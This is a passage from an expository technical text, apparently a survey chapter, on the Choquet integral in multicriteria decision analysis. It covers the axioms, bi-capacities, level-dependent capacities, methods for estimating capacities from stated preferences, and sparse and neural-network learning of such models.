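so the differences between these options are proportional to differences in uᵢ, whatever the capacity is. This lets the analyst construct the value functions before knowing any group weights.

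The method does not work if μ(i) is 0. For the two-out-of-three examiner, a candidate who has failed two tests fails overall, however well they did on the third. Even when μ(i) is positive, people may feel that an option that is unacceptable in almost every respect is unacceptable overall. Labreuche and Grabisch suggest holding the other attributes at their perfect levels in that case. If that does not work either, they recommend a purely ordinal model such as the Sugeno integral.

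Neither version works for the examiner, since a candidate who has passed two tests gains nothing from the third. The analyst can still use the Choquet integral by holding one of the other tests at 1 and the other at 0, because the overall score is then the median of 1, uᵢ and 0, which is uᵢ. More generally, the analyst can hold any group of criteria at 1 and the rest at 0, as long as adding the varying criterion to that group increases its weight. The Sugeno integral is harder to use. As Grabisch and Labreuche explain, with the other criteria at 0 it returns the smaller of uᵢ and μ(i). If literature alone weighs 0.3, every literature mark from 6 to 20 then gives the same overall score, so the analyst cannot learn from the answers how much a better mark in that range is worth.

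To find the capacity, the analyst asks the same kind of question about pairs of binary alternatives. Three criteria give 28 pairs, and ten give 523,776. Because there can be so many pairs and the options are so artificial, Grabisch and Labreuche regard this step as more theoretical than practical and would rather infer the capacity from judgements about realistic options. The reference levels are still needed, however, because the value functions depend on them.

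### Axioms for scores on a common scale

Even when the scores are commensurate, the analyst has to justify combining them with a Choquet integral. Schmeidler's theorem relies on comonotonic additivity: if two options rank the criteria in the same order, adding their scores criterion by criterion also adds their overall scores. Couceiro and Marichal (2011) mention an alternative, horizontal min-additivity, which requires that cutting a set of scores at any level and scoring the two parts separately gives the same total as scoring the whole set. Cutting student A's marks at 12 gives (12, 12, 10) and (6, 4, 0), which score 11 and 2.9, adding up to the student's overall score of 13.9.

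Both conditions are easy to check in a formula but hard to put to a decision maker, who has never had to add one candidate's marks to another's. Marichal finds Schmeidler's version unattractive for decisions with several criteria and proposes four other axioms:

- The overall score is linear in the group weights.
- It never falls when a criterion score rises.
- If all the criteria scores undergo the same change of unit and origin, the overall score undergoes it too.
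- A binary alternative that satisfies a group of criteria gets that group's weight as its score.

Only the Choquet integral satisfies all four axioms. The proof starts with pass-or-fail rules, such as the rule that both sciences must be satisfactory. Suppose student A has 18 in mathematics, 16 in physics and 10 in literature. Raising A's literature mark to 16 cannot lower the overall score. The new profile, (18, 16, 16), is 16 in everything plus 2 extra in mathematics. Mathematics alone does not satisfy the rule, so this profile scores 16, and A scores at most 16. Lowering A's mathematics mark to 16 instead cannot raise the overall score. That profile, (16, 16, 10), is 10 in everything plus 6 extra in both sciences, which together satisfy the rule. It therefore scores 10 + 6 = 16, and A scores at least 16. A's score must then be 16, the lower of the two science marks. By the same argument,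 any rule that requires all the criteria in a group gives the lowest score in that group. Every capacity is a sum of such rules multiplied by their Möbius coefficients, so linearity gives the minimum form of the Choquet integral.

Labreuche and Grabisch prove a stronger result, in which the change of unit and origin only has to carry over for binary alternatives. They derive this condition and the one about group weights from their measurement procedure and the assumption that an option with the same score on every criterion gets that score overall. Monotonicity is hard to dispute, but linearity is less secure, because the procedure implies it only for options with at most two different scores. For other options, they argue that if two decision makers agree to average their group weights, each option should get the average of its two overall scores. This is reasonable, but someone could accept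 every answer in the questionnaire and still reject it.

Multilinear utility satisfies all of Marichal's axioms except the one about changes of unit and origin. An analyst who denies that the scores are degrees of satisfaction on one scale can reject that axiom.

All these theorems take the scores as given and do not cover the value functions that produce them. Given the scores, the decision maker's ranking of all possible profiles determines a unique capacity. For instance, one can find the weight of mathematics and physics together by asking which student with equal marks in every subject the school considers exactly as good as a student with perfect marks in both sciences and 0 in literature.

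### Finding the common scale in the preferences

Timonin starts with only a ranking of options, with no scores and no agreed way to compare levels across attributes, which may be as different as colour and fuel consumption. The theorem gives conditions under which a Choquet integral can represent this ranking for some choice of value functions and capacity.

An observer can infer from a buyer's trade-offs where two scores are equal. Suppose fuel consumption and speed each have a weight of 0.3 alone and 1 together. When fuel consumption has the lower score, its weight is 0.7 and that of speed is 0.3, so a small improvement in its score is worth 2.3 times as much as the same improvement in the score for speed. When fuel consumption has the higher score, the ratio is 0.43. If the buyer's trade-offs switch between these ratios at a car with 8 litres and 150 km/h, the observer can conclude that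 the two levels have the same score.

Timonin turns this into an axiom with a condition called triple cancellation. Let a, b, c and d be levels of one attribute and p, q, r and s levels of another, with everything else fixed, and let ≽ mean "at least as good as". The condition is:

if (b, q) ≽ (a, p), (a, r) ≽ (b, s) and (c, p) ≽ (d, q), then (c, r) ≽ (d, s).

An additive model always satisfies triple cancellation, because the premises mean that the step from d to c is worth at least as much as the step from p to q, which is worth at least as much as the step from b to a, which is worth at least as much as the step from r to s. A Choquet integral satisfies it only as long as the two criteria stay in the same order. For any car, the axiom considers the set of cars with the same or better fuel consumption and the same or lower speed, and the set with the same or worse fuel consumption and the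 same or higher speed. It requires triple cancellation to hold in at least one of these sets. If it holds only in the first, fuel consumption must have the higher score in the original car, because improving fuel consumption or lowering speed then never changes the order.

These comparisons must not form a cycle, such as fuel consumption above speed, speed above comfort and comfort above fuel consumption. Other axioms require that differences between levels keep the same order whichever attribute is used to measure them, and that levels are fine enough for exact ties. Timonin also assumes that, for every group of interacting criteria, there are at least two options on which all the criteria in the group have equal scores. Without this assumption, the worst level of one attribute might score higher than the best level of another. Some orderings of the criteria by score would then never occur,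 and the preferences could not determine the capacity uniquely.

Under these assumptions, the value functions within a group of interacting criteria are unique up to a common change of unit and origin. If all the criteria interact, directly or through a chain of others, the capacity is unique. If they fall into separate groups, each group can have its own unit, and the capacity depends on the units chosen. Suppose mathematics and physics have Möbius coefficients of 0.4 each and −0.2 for the pair, while literature has 0.4 and interacts with neither. If the scores in both sciences are doubled, halving the science coefficients keeps the ranking of students the same. Rescaling all the coefficients to sum to 1 then gives 0.29, 0.29 and −0.14 for the sciences and 0.57 for literature. The weight of literature is therefore meaningful only once the units are fixed.

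Levels at which one criterion alone decides the overall score are an exception. If the overall score is the lowest of the criterion scores, applying the same increasing transformation to all of them leaves the ranking unchanged, so the preferences determine only the order of those scores.

Labreuche's *An Axiomatization of the Choquet Integral and Its Utility Functions* (2012) had already dropped the assumption that the criteria are commensurate. According to Timonin, Labreuche's approach places conditions on the utility functions, whereas Timonin's own axioms concern only the decision maker's preferences.

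These results change what commensurateness means. With reference levels, the decision maker judges two levels equally satisfactory, and the model predicts that trade-offs will switch there. In Timonin's theorem, two levels have equal scores because the trade-offs switch there. A buyer might call 8 litres and 150 km/h equally satisfactory but start to favour speed at 7 litres, in which case the reference levels would give the wrong model even though the buyer answered every question honestly. An analyst can in principle check for this by looking for the switch, but finding it takes many precise judgements of indifference, and there is no switch between criteria that do not interact.

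### Scores above and below a neutral point

Unacceptable levels are hard to imagine, and many people find it more natural to sort levels into good and bad. A bipolar scale gives a score of 0 to a neutral level, positive scores to attractive levels and negative scores to repulsive ones. The second reference level, with a score of 1, can be one the decision maker would be fully content with, even if better levels are possible, like the satisficing level in Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality. Grabisch and Labreuche admit that the existence of such absolute levels is debatable, but they cite support from psychology and applications.

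There are two simple ways to extend the Choquet integral to negative scores. Let f⁺ be an option's scores with every negative score replaced by 0, let f⁻ be the sizes of its negative scores with every positive one replaced by 0, and write C(f; μ) for the Choquet integral of f with capacity μ. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Bi-capacities Part II*, define the two versions as

asymmetric integral: C(f⁺; μ) − C(f⁻; μ*),
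symmetric integral: C(f⁺; μ) − C(f⁻; μ),

where μ* is the conjugate capacity. The symmetric version is also called the Šipoš integral.

The asymmetric integral applies the usual sorting formula to negative numbers. Adding a constant to all the scores adds the same constant to the result, so the position of the neutral point doesn't matter, whereas it does in the symmetric integral. Suppose a student scores 5 in mathematics, 0 in physics and −5 in literature, on a scale where 0 is neutral. With the school's capacity, the mathematics mark adds 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 in both versions. The literature mark subtracts 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 in the asymmetric version, because 0.5 is what a perfect student loses by failing literature, and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 in the symmetric version. The student's overall score is therefore −0.25 in the asymmetric version, slightly below neutral, and 0.75 in the symmetric version, above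 neutral.

### A preference that depends on good and bad

Neither version can represent some rules that refer to the neutral point. Grabisch and Labreuche describe a director who scores students from −10 to 10 in mathematics, statistics and language. For students who are good at mathematics, language matters more than statistics. For students who are bad at mathematics, statistics matters more than language. Four students have these marks:

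| Student | Mathematics | Statistics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 6 | −3 |
| X | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Y | −1 | 6 | −3 |
| Z | −1 | 5 | −2 |

The director ranks the students X, W, Y, Z. The asymmetric integral could reproduce this order if the mathematics marks were 8 and −5 instead of 4 and −1. With a weight of 0.7 for mathematics, alone or together with statistics, and 0.3 for statistics, alone or together with language, X, W, Y and Z would get 5.0, 4.7, −1.7 and −2.0, respectively.

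With the marks in the table, it cannot. Writing M, S and L for the subjects, the scores of the first two students are

W: −3 + 7μ(MS) + 2μ(S),
X: −2 + 6μ(MS) + μ(S).

Putting X first therefore requires μ(MS) + μ(S) < 1. For the other two,

Y: −3 + 2μ(MS) + 7μ(S),
Z: −2 + μ(MS) + 6μ(S),

and preferring Y to Z requires μ(MS) + μ(S) > 1. No capacity satisfies both. Mathematics ranks between statistics and language for all four students, so moving it from 4 to −1 doesn't change the weights of the other two subjects.

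The symmetric integral fails for a different reason. Student W gains one more mark in statistics than X and loses one more in language, so preferring X to W requires μ(L) > μ(S), while preferring Y to Z requires the opposite. Using separate capacities for gains and losses, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman do in cumulative prospect theory, does not help, because the weight of a bad language mark would have to be both above and below the weight of a good statistics mark.

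### Bi-capacities and their limit

A bi-capacity lets the weight of a strength depend on the weaknesses that come with it. For every pair of groups of criteria A and B with no criterion in common, it gives a value v(A, B), the overall score of an option that scores 1 on the criteria in A, −1 on those in B and 0 (neutral) on the rest. Adding a criterion to A never lowers this value, and adding one to B never raises it. An option with the same score on every criterion, whether −1, 0 or 1, gets that score overall.

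To score other options, the analyst sorts the criteria by their distance from neutral and multiplies each rise in distance by the value of the good and bad criteria that reach it. Student W has distances of 4, 6 and 3, so the overall score is

3v(MS, L) + v(MS, ∅) + 2v(S, ∅).

The director's ranking now leads to two requirements that are compatible:

v(MS, ∅) − v(MS, L) > v(S, ∅),
v(S, L) > 0.

When mathematics and statistics are good, a bad language mark must lower the overall score by more than a good statistics mark alone would raise it. When mathematics is neutral, a good statistics mark must outweigh a bad language mark. The values v(MS, ∅) = 0.9, v(MS, L) = 0.3, v(S, ∅) = 0.4, v(S, L) = 0.1 and v(S, ML) = −0.3 satisfy both conditions and give overall scores of 2.8 for X, 2.6 for W, 1.1 for Y and 1.0 for Z.

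This flexibility requires 3ⁿ values, because each criterion can be good, bad or neutral. That means 27 values with three criteria and 59,049 with ten, compared with 1,024 group weights for ten criteria in an ordinary capacity. The value functions also need a third reference level, with a score of −1, because the two halves of each scale can have different weights and the analyst has to construct them separately. Grabisch and Labreuche propose a smaller version in which only some criteria, such as mathematics, can change how the good and bad scores on the others combine. With ten criteria, only one of which can do this, 3,069 values are enough. *Construction of a Bi-capacity and Its Utility Functions* (Labreuche, 2014) shows how to construct the model without assuming commensurate scales.

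Even a bi-capacity cannot represent the director's rules for every set of marks. If W and X had 1 in mathematics instead of 4, mathematics would be the mark closest to neutral for all four students. The difference between W and X would then be v(S, L), which is also the difference between Y and Z, so the model could not rank both X above W and Y above Z.

Grabisch and Labreuche report a general result that explains why. Suppose the overall score is continuous and is given by one linear formula when mathematics is slightly above neutral and by another when it is slightly below. At a mathematics mark of 0, both formulas must give the same score for a range of statistics and language marks, which is possible only if statistics and language each have the same weight in both. The relative importance of the two subjects therefore cannot change as mathematics passes through the neutral point. This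 holds for every continuous, piecewise linear model, however many parameters it has.

They respond by weakening the director's rules so that the rules don't apply when mathematics is the mark closest to neutral, arguing that the distinction between good and bad means little there. That is plausible for mathematics marks of 1 and −1, but less convincing for a student with 4 in mathematics, 9 in statistics and −7 in language. Mathematics is again closest to neutral, yet the student is clearly good at it, and changing the 4 to −4 would still not change the trade-off between the other subjects.

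The restriction to piecewise linear models matters more than the number of parameters. Convert the marks to scores from 0 to 1, so that neutral is 0.5, and take the multilinear function

U = 0.4M + 0.35S + 0.25L − 0.1MS + 0.1ML.

An extra unit of statistics adds 0.35 − 0.1M and an extra unit of language adds 0.25 + 0.1M. These are equal at M = 0.5, so language counts for more when M is above 0.5 and statistics when it is below. The function is continuous, never falls when a score rises, gives 0.5 to a student who is neutral in everything, and satisfies both of the director's rules for all marks. It needs no more weights than an ordinary capacity, but the preferences it represents are weak near the neutral point, where Y beats Z by only 0.0005. This is arguably an advantage if the director thinks small differences around neutral hardly matter.

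### Capacities that change with the level

Other decision makers want criteria to interact differently at high and low levels of performance. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2019), in *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, describe a dean who marks mathematics and physics out of 30. Among students with at least 26 in both, the dean prefers balanced marks. Among students with at most 25 in both, the dean prefers one relatively good mark, because it gives the student something to build on. The dean ranks six students in the order of this table:

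| Mathematics | Physics | Level-dependent score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28 | 28.0 |
| 26 | 30 | 27.6 |
| 30 | 26 | 27.2 |
| 25 | 21 | 23.8 |
| 21 | 25 | 23.4 |
| 23 | 23 | 23.0 |

No single capacity can produce this order, because ranking (28, 28) above (26, 30) requires physics alone to weigh less than 0.5, while ranking (21, 25) above (23, 23) requires it to weigh more than 0.5. A level-dependent capacity uses different group weights for different parts of the scale, and the overall score is the sum of the Choquet integrals for each part. The scores in the table use weights of 0.7 for mathematics and 0.6 for physics up to 25 marks, and 0.3 for mathematics and 0.4 for physics above 25.

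Arcidiacono and colleagues show that a weighted mean cannot reproduce the dean's ranking, even if its weights are allowed to change at 25 marks. They do not consider additive models with curved value functions, one of which fits. It assigns values of 0, 1, 5, 6, 9 and 10 to mathematics marks of 21, 23, 25, 26, 28 and 30, and values of 0, 1, 4, 6, 10 and 12 to the same marks in physics. The six students' totals are then 19, 18, 16, 5, 4 and 2, in the dean's order. Rising returns at the bottom of the scale and falling returns at the top explain the ranking without any interaction, so an analyst needs other evidence before adding a second capacity.

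Each extra part of the scale adds a complete set of group weights. With ten criteria and two parts, general capacities have 2,044 free parameters and pairwise ones have 108. The analyst also has to choose where the parts meet. Arcidiacono and colleagues warn against break points that make the model fit but that the decision maker would find artificial. They also propose a version in which the weights change continuously between reference levels, so that they don't jump between 25 and 26 marks.

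With a single break at the neutral point, the level-dependent model is equivalent to using separate capacities for gains and losses, which could not represent the director's ranking of W, X, Y and Z. Moving the break or adding more breaks does not help. W differs from X only at levels between −3 and −2 and between 5 and 6. Y differs from Z at the same levels and with the same groups of subjects, so every level-dependent capacity that ranks X above W also ranks Z above Y.

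## Estimating a capacity from stated preferences

Few decision makers can state the weight of a group of criteria, but most can say which of two realistic options they prefer. If the analyst knows the value functions, each preference becomes a linear inequality on the capacity. Usually many capacities satisfy all the inequalities, so the analyst must either choose one or work out what they have in common.

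### Preferences as linear inequalities

Once the analyst knows an option's scores, and therefore their order, the Choquet integral is a sum of group weights multiplied by known numbers. For any capacity μ, a student with 18 in mathematics, 12 in physics and 16 in literature gets 12 + 4μ(ML) + 2μ(M). A student with 18, 14 and 14 in the same subjects gets 14 + 4μ(M).

Suppose the school prefers the first of these students to the second. It also prefers a student with 8, 14 and 14 to one with 8, 12 and 16. If a preference means a lead of at least half a mark, the analyst needs six weights that satisfy

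4μ(ML) − 2μ(M) − 2 ≥ 0.5,
2μ(PL) − 4μ(L) ≥ 0.5,

together with the twelve monotonicity constraints.

Grabisch, Kojadinovic and Meyer (2008), in *A review of methods for capacity identification*, add other kinds of statement to the same program. Shapley values and interaction indices are also linear in the capacity, so a statement such as "mathematics is more important than literature" becomes another linear inequality. The decision maker usually judges no more than about 20 options, because comparing them takes a long time.

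Sometimes no capacity satisfies all the constraints. The decision maker may have contradicted themselves or violated dominance, in which case the analyst should review the answers. If the model is too restricted, allowing interactions among larger groups of criteria may help. If even a general capacity fails, the preferences are incompatible with a Choquet integral of these scores.

### Choosing one capacity

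The school's own capacity satisfies both inequalities, with leads of 0.7 and 0.6 marks, but infinitely many other capacities also satisfy them. Most estimation methods use the same constraints and differ in what they minimise or maximise.

| Method | What it optimises | Unique solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Squared distance from overall scores that the decision maker supplies | Not always |
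| Maximum separation | The smallest lead of a preferred option over the other | Not always |
| Minimum variance | Evenness of what each criterion adds to each group | Yes, if any capacity fits |
| Minimum distance | Closeness to a capacity chosen in advance, such as equal weights | Yes, if any capacity fits |

Least squares needs more information than the others, since a decision maker who can rank options may be unable to give each one an overall score. Jean-Luc Marichal and Marc Roubens's maximum separation method needs only a ranking and a linear program. In the school's case the largest possible lead is 2 marks in both comparisons, and two very different formulas achieve it:

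- the lower of the literature mark and the better science mark
- the higher of the physics mark and the lower of the other two marks

Literature is the most important subject in the first formula, with a Shapley value of 2/3, and physics is the most important in the second. The method gives no reason to choose between the two formulas, and a linear-programming solver returns one of the solutions.

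In *Minimum variance capacity identification*, Kojadinovic looks for the least specific capacity that fits the stated preferences. For each criterion and each group it can join, the method squares the difference between the amount the criterion adds and 1/n. It then minimises the average of these squares, weighted as in the Shapley value. This is a strictly convex quadratic program, so it has at most one solution. For the school, it gives mathematics a weight of 0.287, physics 0.343 and literature 0.231. Mathematics and physics together weigh 0.657, mathematics and literature 0.769, and physics and literature 0.713.

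All three Shapley values are 1/3 in this solution. The interaction index is −0.11 for the sciences, 0.11 for mathematics with literature and 0 for physics with literature. In the school's own capacity, the index for the sciences is −0.45, about four times as strong as in this solution. Minimum variance is a cautious choice when there are few answers, but the interactions it produces can be much weaker than the decision maker's.

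### Seven students compared by four methods

Grabisch and colleagues compare the methods on an invented institute that trains econometricians. Seven students have 18 out of 20 in one or two subjects and 11 in the rest. The institute ranks them in this order:

| Student | Subjects with 18 |
|---|---|
| a | Statistics, English |
| b | Statistics, economics |
| c | Economics, English |
| d | Statistics, probability |
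| e | Economics, management |
| f | Economics |
| g | English |

No additive model fits, because the institute puts English ahead of economics for students who are good at statistics (a before b) and economics ahead of English for students with no other strength (f before g). With interactions limited to pairs and a minimum lead of half a mark, the methods give these results:

| Method | Score of a | Score of g | Statistics | Probability | Economics | Management | English |
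|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 15.00 | 12.00 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Maximum separation | 18.00 | 14.18 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Minimum variance | 15.25 | 12.25 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Minimum distance | 14.95 | 11.95 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The last five columns are Shapley values. All four solutions reproduce the ranking, but maximum separation gives probability almost no importance, although the institute leans towards statistics and probability. The maximum-separation solution also gives student *a* 18 marks, the highest score any Choquet integral could give.

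When the institute sees these values, it adds that statistics is as important as probability, and that economics is as important as management. Maximum separation then gives statistics and probability 0.23 each and the other three subjects 0.18 each. Minimum variance gives almost the same values, except that English gets 0.22. The two added statements bring the methods' results closer together, which is a good reason to show decision makers the fitted importance values and let them object.

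If no capacity fits the stated preferences, a method by Patrick Meyer and Roubens treats the overall scores as unknowns that must follow the decision maker's ranking, and selects the capacity whose Choquet integral comes closest to those scores. The result may violate some of the stated preferences. If a perfect fit exists, there may be infinitely many, and the solver returns one of them unpredictably.

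### Using every capacity that fits

*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* describes drawing only the conclusions that every compatible model supports, instead of choosing one solution. Robust ordinal regression does this for comparisons between options. For two options x and y, a linear program finds the minimum of x's score minus y's over all compatible capacities. If that minimum is not negative, x is at least as good as y under every compatible capacity.

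For example, the school's first preference requires μ(ML) to be at least 0.625. A student with 20 in mathematics and literature and 0 in physics therefore scores at least 12.5 and ranks above a student with 12 in every subject. But the two preferences do not determine whether a student with 14, 15 and 15 ranks above one with 18, 16 and 10. The school's own capacity puts the first student ahead by 1 mark, while another compatible capacity puts the second ahead by more than 3.

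For comparisons like this, an analyst can ask how often each result occurs. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) draws many compatible capacities at random and counts how often each option comes first. Take a decision maker with two criteria who prefers (0.4, 0.4) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each criterion has a weight below 0.4. They now have to choose among three options:

| Option | Scores | Choquet integral | Share of first places |
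|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 69% |
| X | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.3 + 0.3w₁ | 15% |
| Y | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 + 0.6w₂ | 16% |

The shares are based on treating every pair of weights below 0.4 as equally likely. X then beats the balanced option 17% of the time. Herin instead draws pairwise capacities by mixing simple pass-or-fail rules in random proportions. With two criteria, this procedure draws weights closer to 0.4 more often, and X beats the balanced option 25% of the time. The percentages depend on the sampling method as well as the decision maker's preferences, so they are not probabilities that an option is right.

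### Questions that reduce regret

An analyst who can ask more questions should ask those that matter for the choice. The maximum regret of an option is the most the decision maker could lose by choosing it, over all compatible capacities and all competing options. The balanced option's maximum regret is 0.04, because Y could score 0.44. The maximum regret is 0.14 for X and 0.22 for Y, so the balanced option is the best choice for now under the minimax regret rule.

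The analyst can next ask whether the decision maker prefers the balanced option or Y, its strongest competitor. If they prefer the balanced option, w₂ is at most 1/3 and that option's maximum regret falls to 0.02. If they prefer Y, w₂ is at least 1/3 and Y becomes the recommendation, also with a maximum regret of 0.02. Either answer halves the maximum regret. The analyst can stop asking questions once the maximum regret is small enough to ignore, even if the capacity is still largely unknown.

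Nawal Benabbou, Patrice Perny and Paolo Viappiani developed this kind of questioning for Choquet integrals in a 2017 paper on choice, ranking and sorting. The method's weak point is that each answer becomes a permanent constraint, so a careless answer can exclude the capacity that best describes the decision maker.

Herin proposes a version that tolerates mistakes. It starts with a large random sample of candidate capacities, 5,000 in most of the tests, and repeats these steps:

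1. Draw two options at random and divide the remaining candidates into those that favour the first option and those that favour the second.
2. In each camp, find the candidate that contradicts the fewest past answers.
3. If the two error rates are similar, ask the decision maker and record the answer, but keep all the candidates.
4. If one camp's best candidate has a much higher error rate, drop that camp without asking.

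The procedure ends when the maximum regret of the recommended option is low enough. Herin proves that with a suitable margin in step 4, the best candidate survives with high probability. That margin is so large that it can require very many questions, so Herin multiplies it by a factor below 1, although the proof does not cover the reduced margin.

A simple test has 21 options that trade one criterion against another, so the best option is at one end of the list or the other. The ordinary method stops after one answer. It recommends the right option in 89% of simulations when 10% of answers are wrong and in 74% when 30% are wrong, which is close to the chance that a single answer is correct. With the margin reduced to a twentieth, Herin's method succeeds in 99% of simulations after 3.5 questions on average at the 10% error rate, and in 90% after 14 questions at the 30% rate. The simulated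 errors are independent of each other, so these results don't cover a decision maker who systematically misunderstands a criterion, a mistake that more questions won't correct.

### Why value functions and capacity belong together

All the methods so far assume that the analyst has the right scores. Bouyssou and colleagues favour learning the value functions and the capacity at the same time. An error in a value function can appear in the estimated capacity as interaction between criteria, not just as noise.

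Suppose a decision maker's overall score is the average of the square roots of two attribute levels, both between 0 and 1, so the criteria do not interact. The analyst assumes linear value functions and uses the levels themselves as scores. The decision maker is indifferent among (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.25, 0.25), since each is worth 0.5. With linear scores, the Choquet integral can reproduce this only if the capacity of each criterion alone is 0.25. The interaction index is then 0.5, which looks like strong synergy.

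If the analyst instead collects overall scores for options spread evenly over all levels and fits them by least squares, each criterion gets a weight of about 0.81 and the interaction index is −0.63, which looks like strong redundancy. The two estimation methods suggest opposite interactions for the same decision maker, and neither interaction is real. Under the first method, the model has to lower the specialists' scores to that of a modest balanced option. Under the second, it has to raise the overall scores, because the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number.

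More comparisons would reveal the problem. The decision maker is also indifferent between (1, 0.25) and (0.5625, 0.5625), both worth 0.75. With linear value functions, this requires a weight of 0.42 for the first criterion, not 0.25, so no capacity fits. An analyst who fixed the value functions in advance might blame the Choquet integral or careless answers, when square-root value functions and equal additive weights would fit all the stated preferences.

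Learning the scores and weights jointly makes the estimation problem harder to solve. It is no longer a linear program, because it contains products of unknown scores and unknown weights, and the order of an option's scores may change during the search. The extra unknowns also make it easier to fit accidental patterns, so joint learning needs more preferences.

### Sparse learning, step by step

With many criteria, the analyst may suspect that only a few groups interact without knowing which. Herin and colleagues let the preferences select the groups. They take the value functions as known and choose the Möbius coefficients that minimise

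total error on the examples + λ × (sum of |m(G)| over all groups G of two or more criteria).

The error on a preference is the amount by which the preferred option falls short of the required lead. The number λ sets how heavily the model penalizes interaction between criteria. The penalty doesn't apply to single criteria, so as λ grows the model moves towards a weighted mean. Because the penalty uses absolute values, its rate per unit is the same however small a coefficient is. A coefficient that doesn't reduce the error enough to offset its penalty therefore becomes exactly 0. A squared penalty would shrink such coefficients but rarely remove them.

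A linear program can handle the absolute values by writing each penalised coefficient as the difference of two non-negative variables. But it needs about three variables for every group of criteria, which comes to roughly 12,000 with 12 criteria and 3.1 million with 20. Herin and colleagues describe the program as hardly solvable beyond a dozen criteria.

Their first step towards a faster method is to replace the absolute values with squares that change from round to round. Each round solves the problem with the penalty

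λ × m(G)² / |m(G) in the previous round|,

plus a tiny constant that prevents division by 0. If a coefficient was 0.5 in the previous round, its square is multiplied by 2, and if it was 0.01, by 100. Small coefficients therefore become more and more expensive and shrink towards 0. When a coefficient stops changing, the fraction equals its absolute value, which is the original penalty. This technique is called iteratively reweighted least squares.

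The squared penalty also allows the second step, solving the dual problem. This problem has one multiplier for each comparison and one more to make the coefficients add up to 1. The multipliers determine the coefficients, so with 500 comparisons the solver only has to find 501 numbers, even if 22 criteria give the model more than four million coefficients.

The dual problem still uses sums over all groups of criteria, which measure how similar two examples are. In the first round every group has the same penalty, and these sums have short formulas. For multilinear utility, two options with scores x and y have the similarity

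(1 + x₁y₁)(1 + x₂y₂) … (1 + xₙyₙ) − 1,

because multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every non-empty group. Twenty-two multiplications thus replace a sum of four million products. A similar formula for the Choquet integral takes about n² steps. In later rounds the penalties differ between groups and the formulas no longer apply, so the method first discards every coefficient that is practically 0.

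### What the synthetic tests found

Herin and colleagues tested the method on simulated decision makers with 7 to 22 criteria. They drew monotone capacities with few non-zero Möbius coefficients, compared pairs of random options and added noise to the overall scores. Each model learned from 500 comparisons and then predicted 1,000 new ones. The error is the share of new pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order.

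On an ordinary computer, the linear program gave no solution beyond 17 criteria, while the dual method handled 22 criteria in less than 450 seconds. Where both methods worked, the dual method was faster and had similar errors. Errors rose with the number of criteria because the number of examples stayed at 500. They were higher for multilinear utility than for the Choquet integral.

The next test compared the sparse method with k-additive models, which exclude interactions in larger groups:

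| Criteria | Error: sparse | Error: pairs | Error: up to triples | Seconds: sparse | Seconds: pairs | Seconds: up to triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 28 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 123 | 21 | 21 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 188 | 345 | 347 |

The sparse method is much more accurate, but the test favoured it because the simulated decision makers had sparse preferences, with interactions in groups of any size. Real decision makers may instead have many weak interactions between pairs. With 16 criteria, the model with triples does no better than guessing. This model includes every pairwise model as a special case, so the cause must be estimation and not a lack of flexibility. It has 695 free parameters but only 500 comparisons to fit them, so overfitting is likely.

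The run times of the k-additive models are also surprisingly long. A pairwise model with 16 criteria has only 136 coefficients, and a program with only those coefficients would presumably run much faster. The table is therefore weak evidence that sparse learning saves time.

The dual method does not enforce monotonicity. Each monotonicity constraint would add a variable to the dual problem, so including them all would remove the method's advantage. For analysts who need a guarantee, Herin and colleagues return to the linear program and add constraints only when a solution violates them. With 12 criteria, this required 152 of the 24,576 constraints on average and took 61 seconds instead of 1,213. With 15 criteria, it took almost an hour on average, though times varied widely between runs, and the program with all the constraints gave no result.

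They also generated preferences with the Hurwicz rule and let the model use both minima and maxima. As the penalty increased, all the terms disappeared except the two in the true rule.

### Learning from a stream of examples

The dual method is limited by the number of examples rather than the number of criteria. Herin writes that the method does not scale beyond a few hundred examples, which is enough for an interview with a decision maker but not for a search engine that continuously records its users' choices.

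Herin's online version updates the model after each comparison instead of re-solving the whole problem. It uses regularized dual averaging, which keeps a running average of how much changing each coefficient would have reduced the error on past examples. A penalized coefficient stays at 0 until this average exceeds the penalty, so a single unusual choice can't create a lasting interaction. A second algorithm adds constraints on the capacity.

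### Choquet layers in neural networks

Neural networks learn from large datasets by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. An unrestricted adjustment could make a capacity non-monotone. Roman Bresson and colleagues avoided this in 2020 with a network whose parameters always describe a valid hierarchy of pairwise Choquet integrals. The network learns the value functions jointly with the capacities.

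Kazmierczak and colleagues write the pairwise integral as a weighted sum of single scores, minima and maxima, with non-negative weights. They compute the weights with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each free parameter by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are always positive and add up to 1. The gradient for each parameter is the product of the prediction error, the current weight, and the difference between the term's value and the integral's output. A weight near 0 therefore hardly changes. This keeps the model sparse, but a useful concept that loses weight early in training may never regain it.

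The Choquet scores also need rescaling before the softmax. They lie between 0 and 1, so an ordinary softmax over six classes could never give any class a probability above about 35%. Kazmierczak and colleagues divide the scores by 0.005, which raised accuracy from 49% to 65% on photographs of everyday places.

Their image classifier, CHOQOLATE, compresses its concepts into eight intermediate scores. They compare it with four other interpretable methods that have the same limit:

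| Dataset | Classes | CHOQOLATE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, dogs and cars | 3 | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Architectural styles | 4 | 68.9% | 58.1% |
| Everyday places | 6 | 64.2% | 56.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 34.2% | 35.8% |

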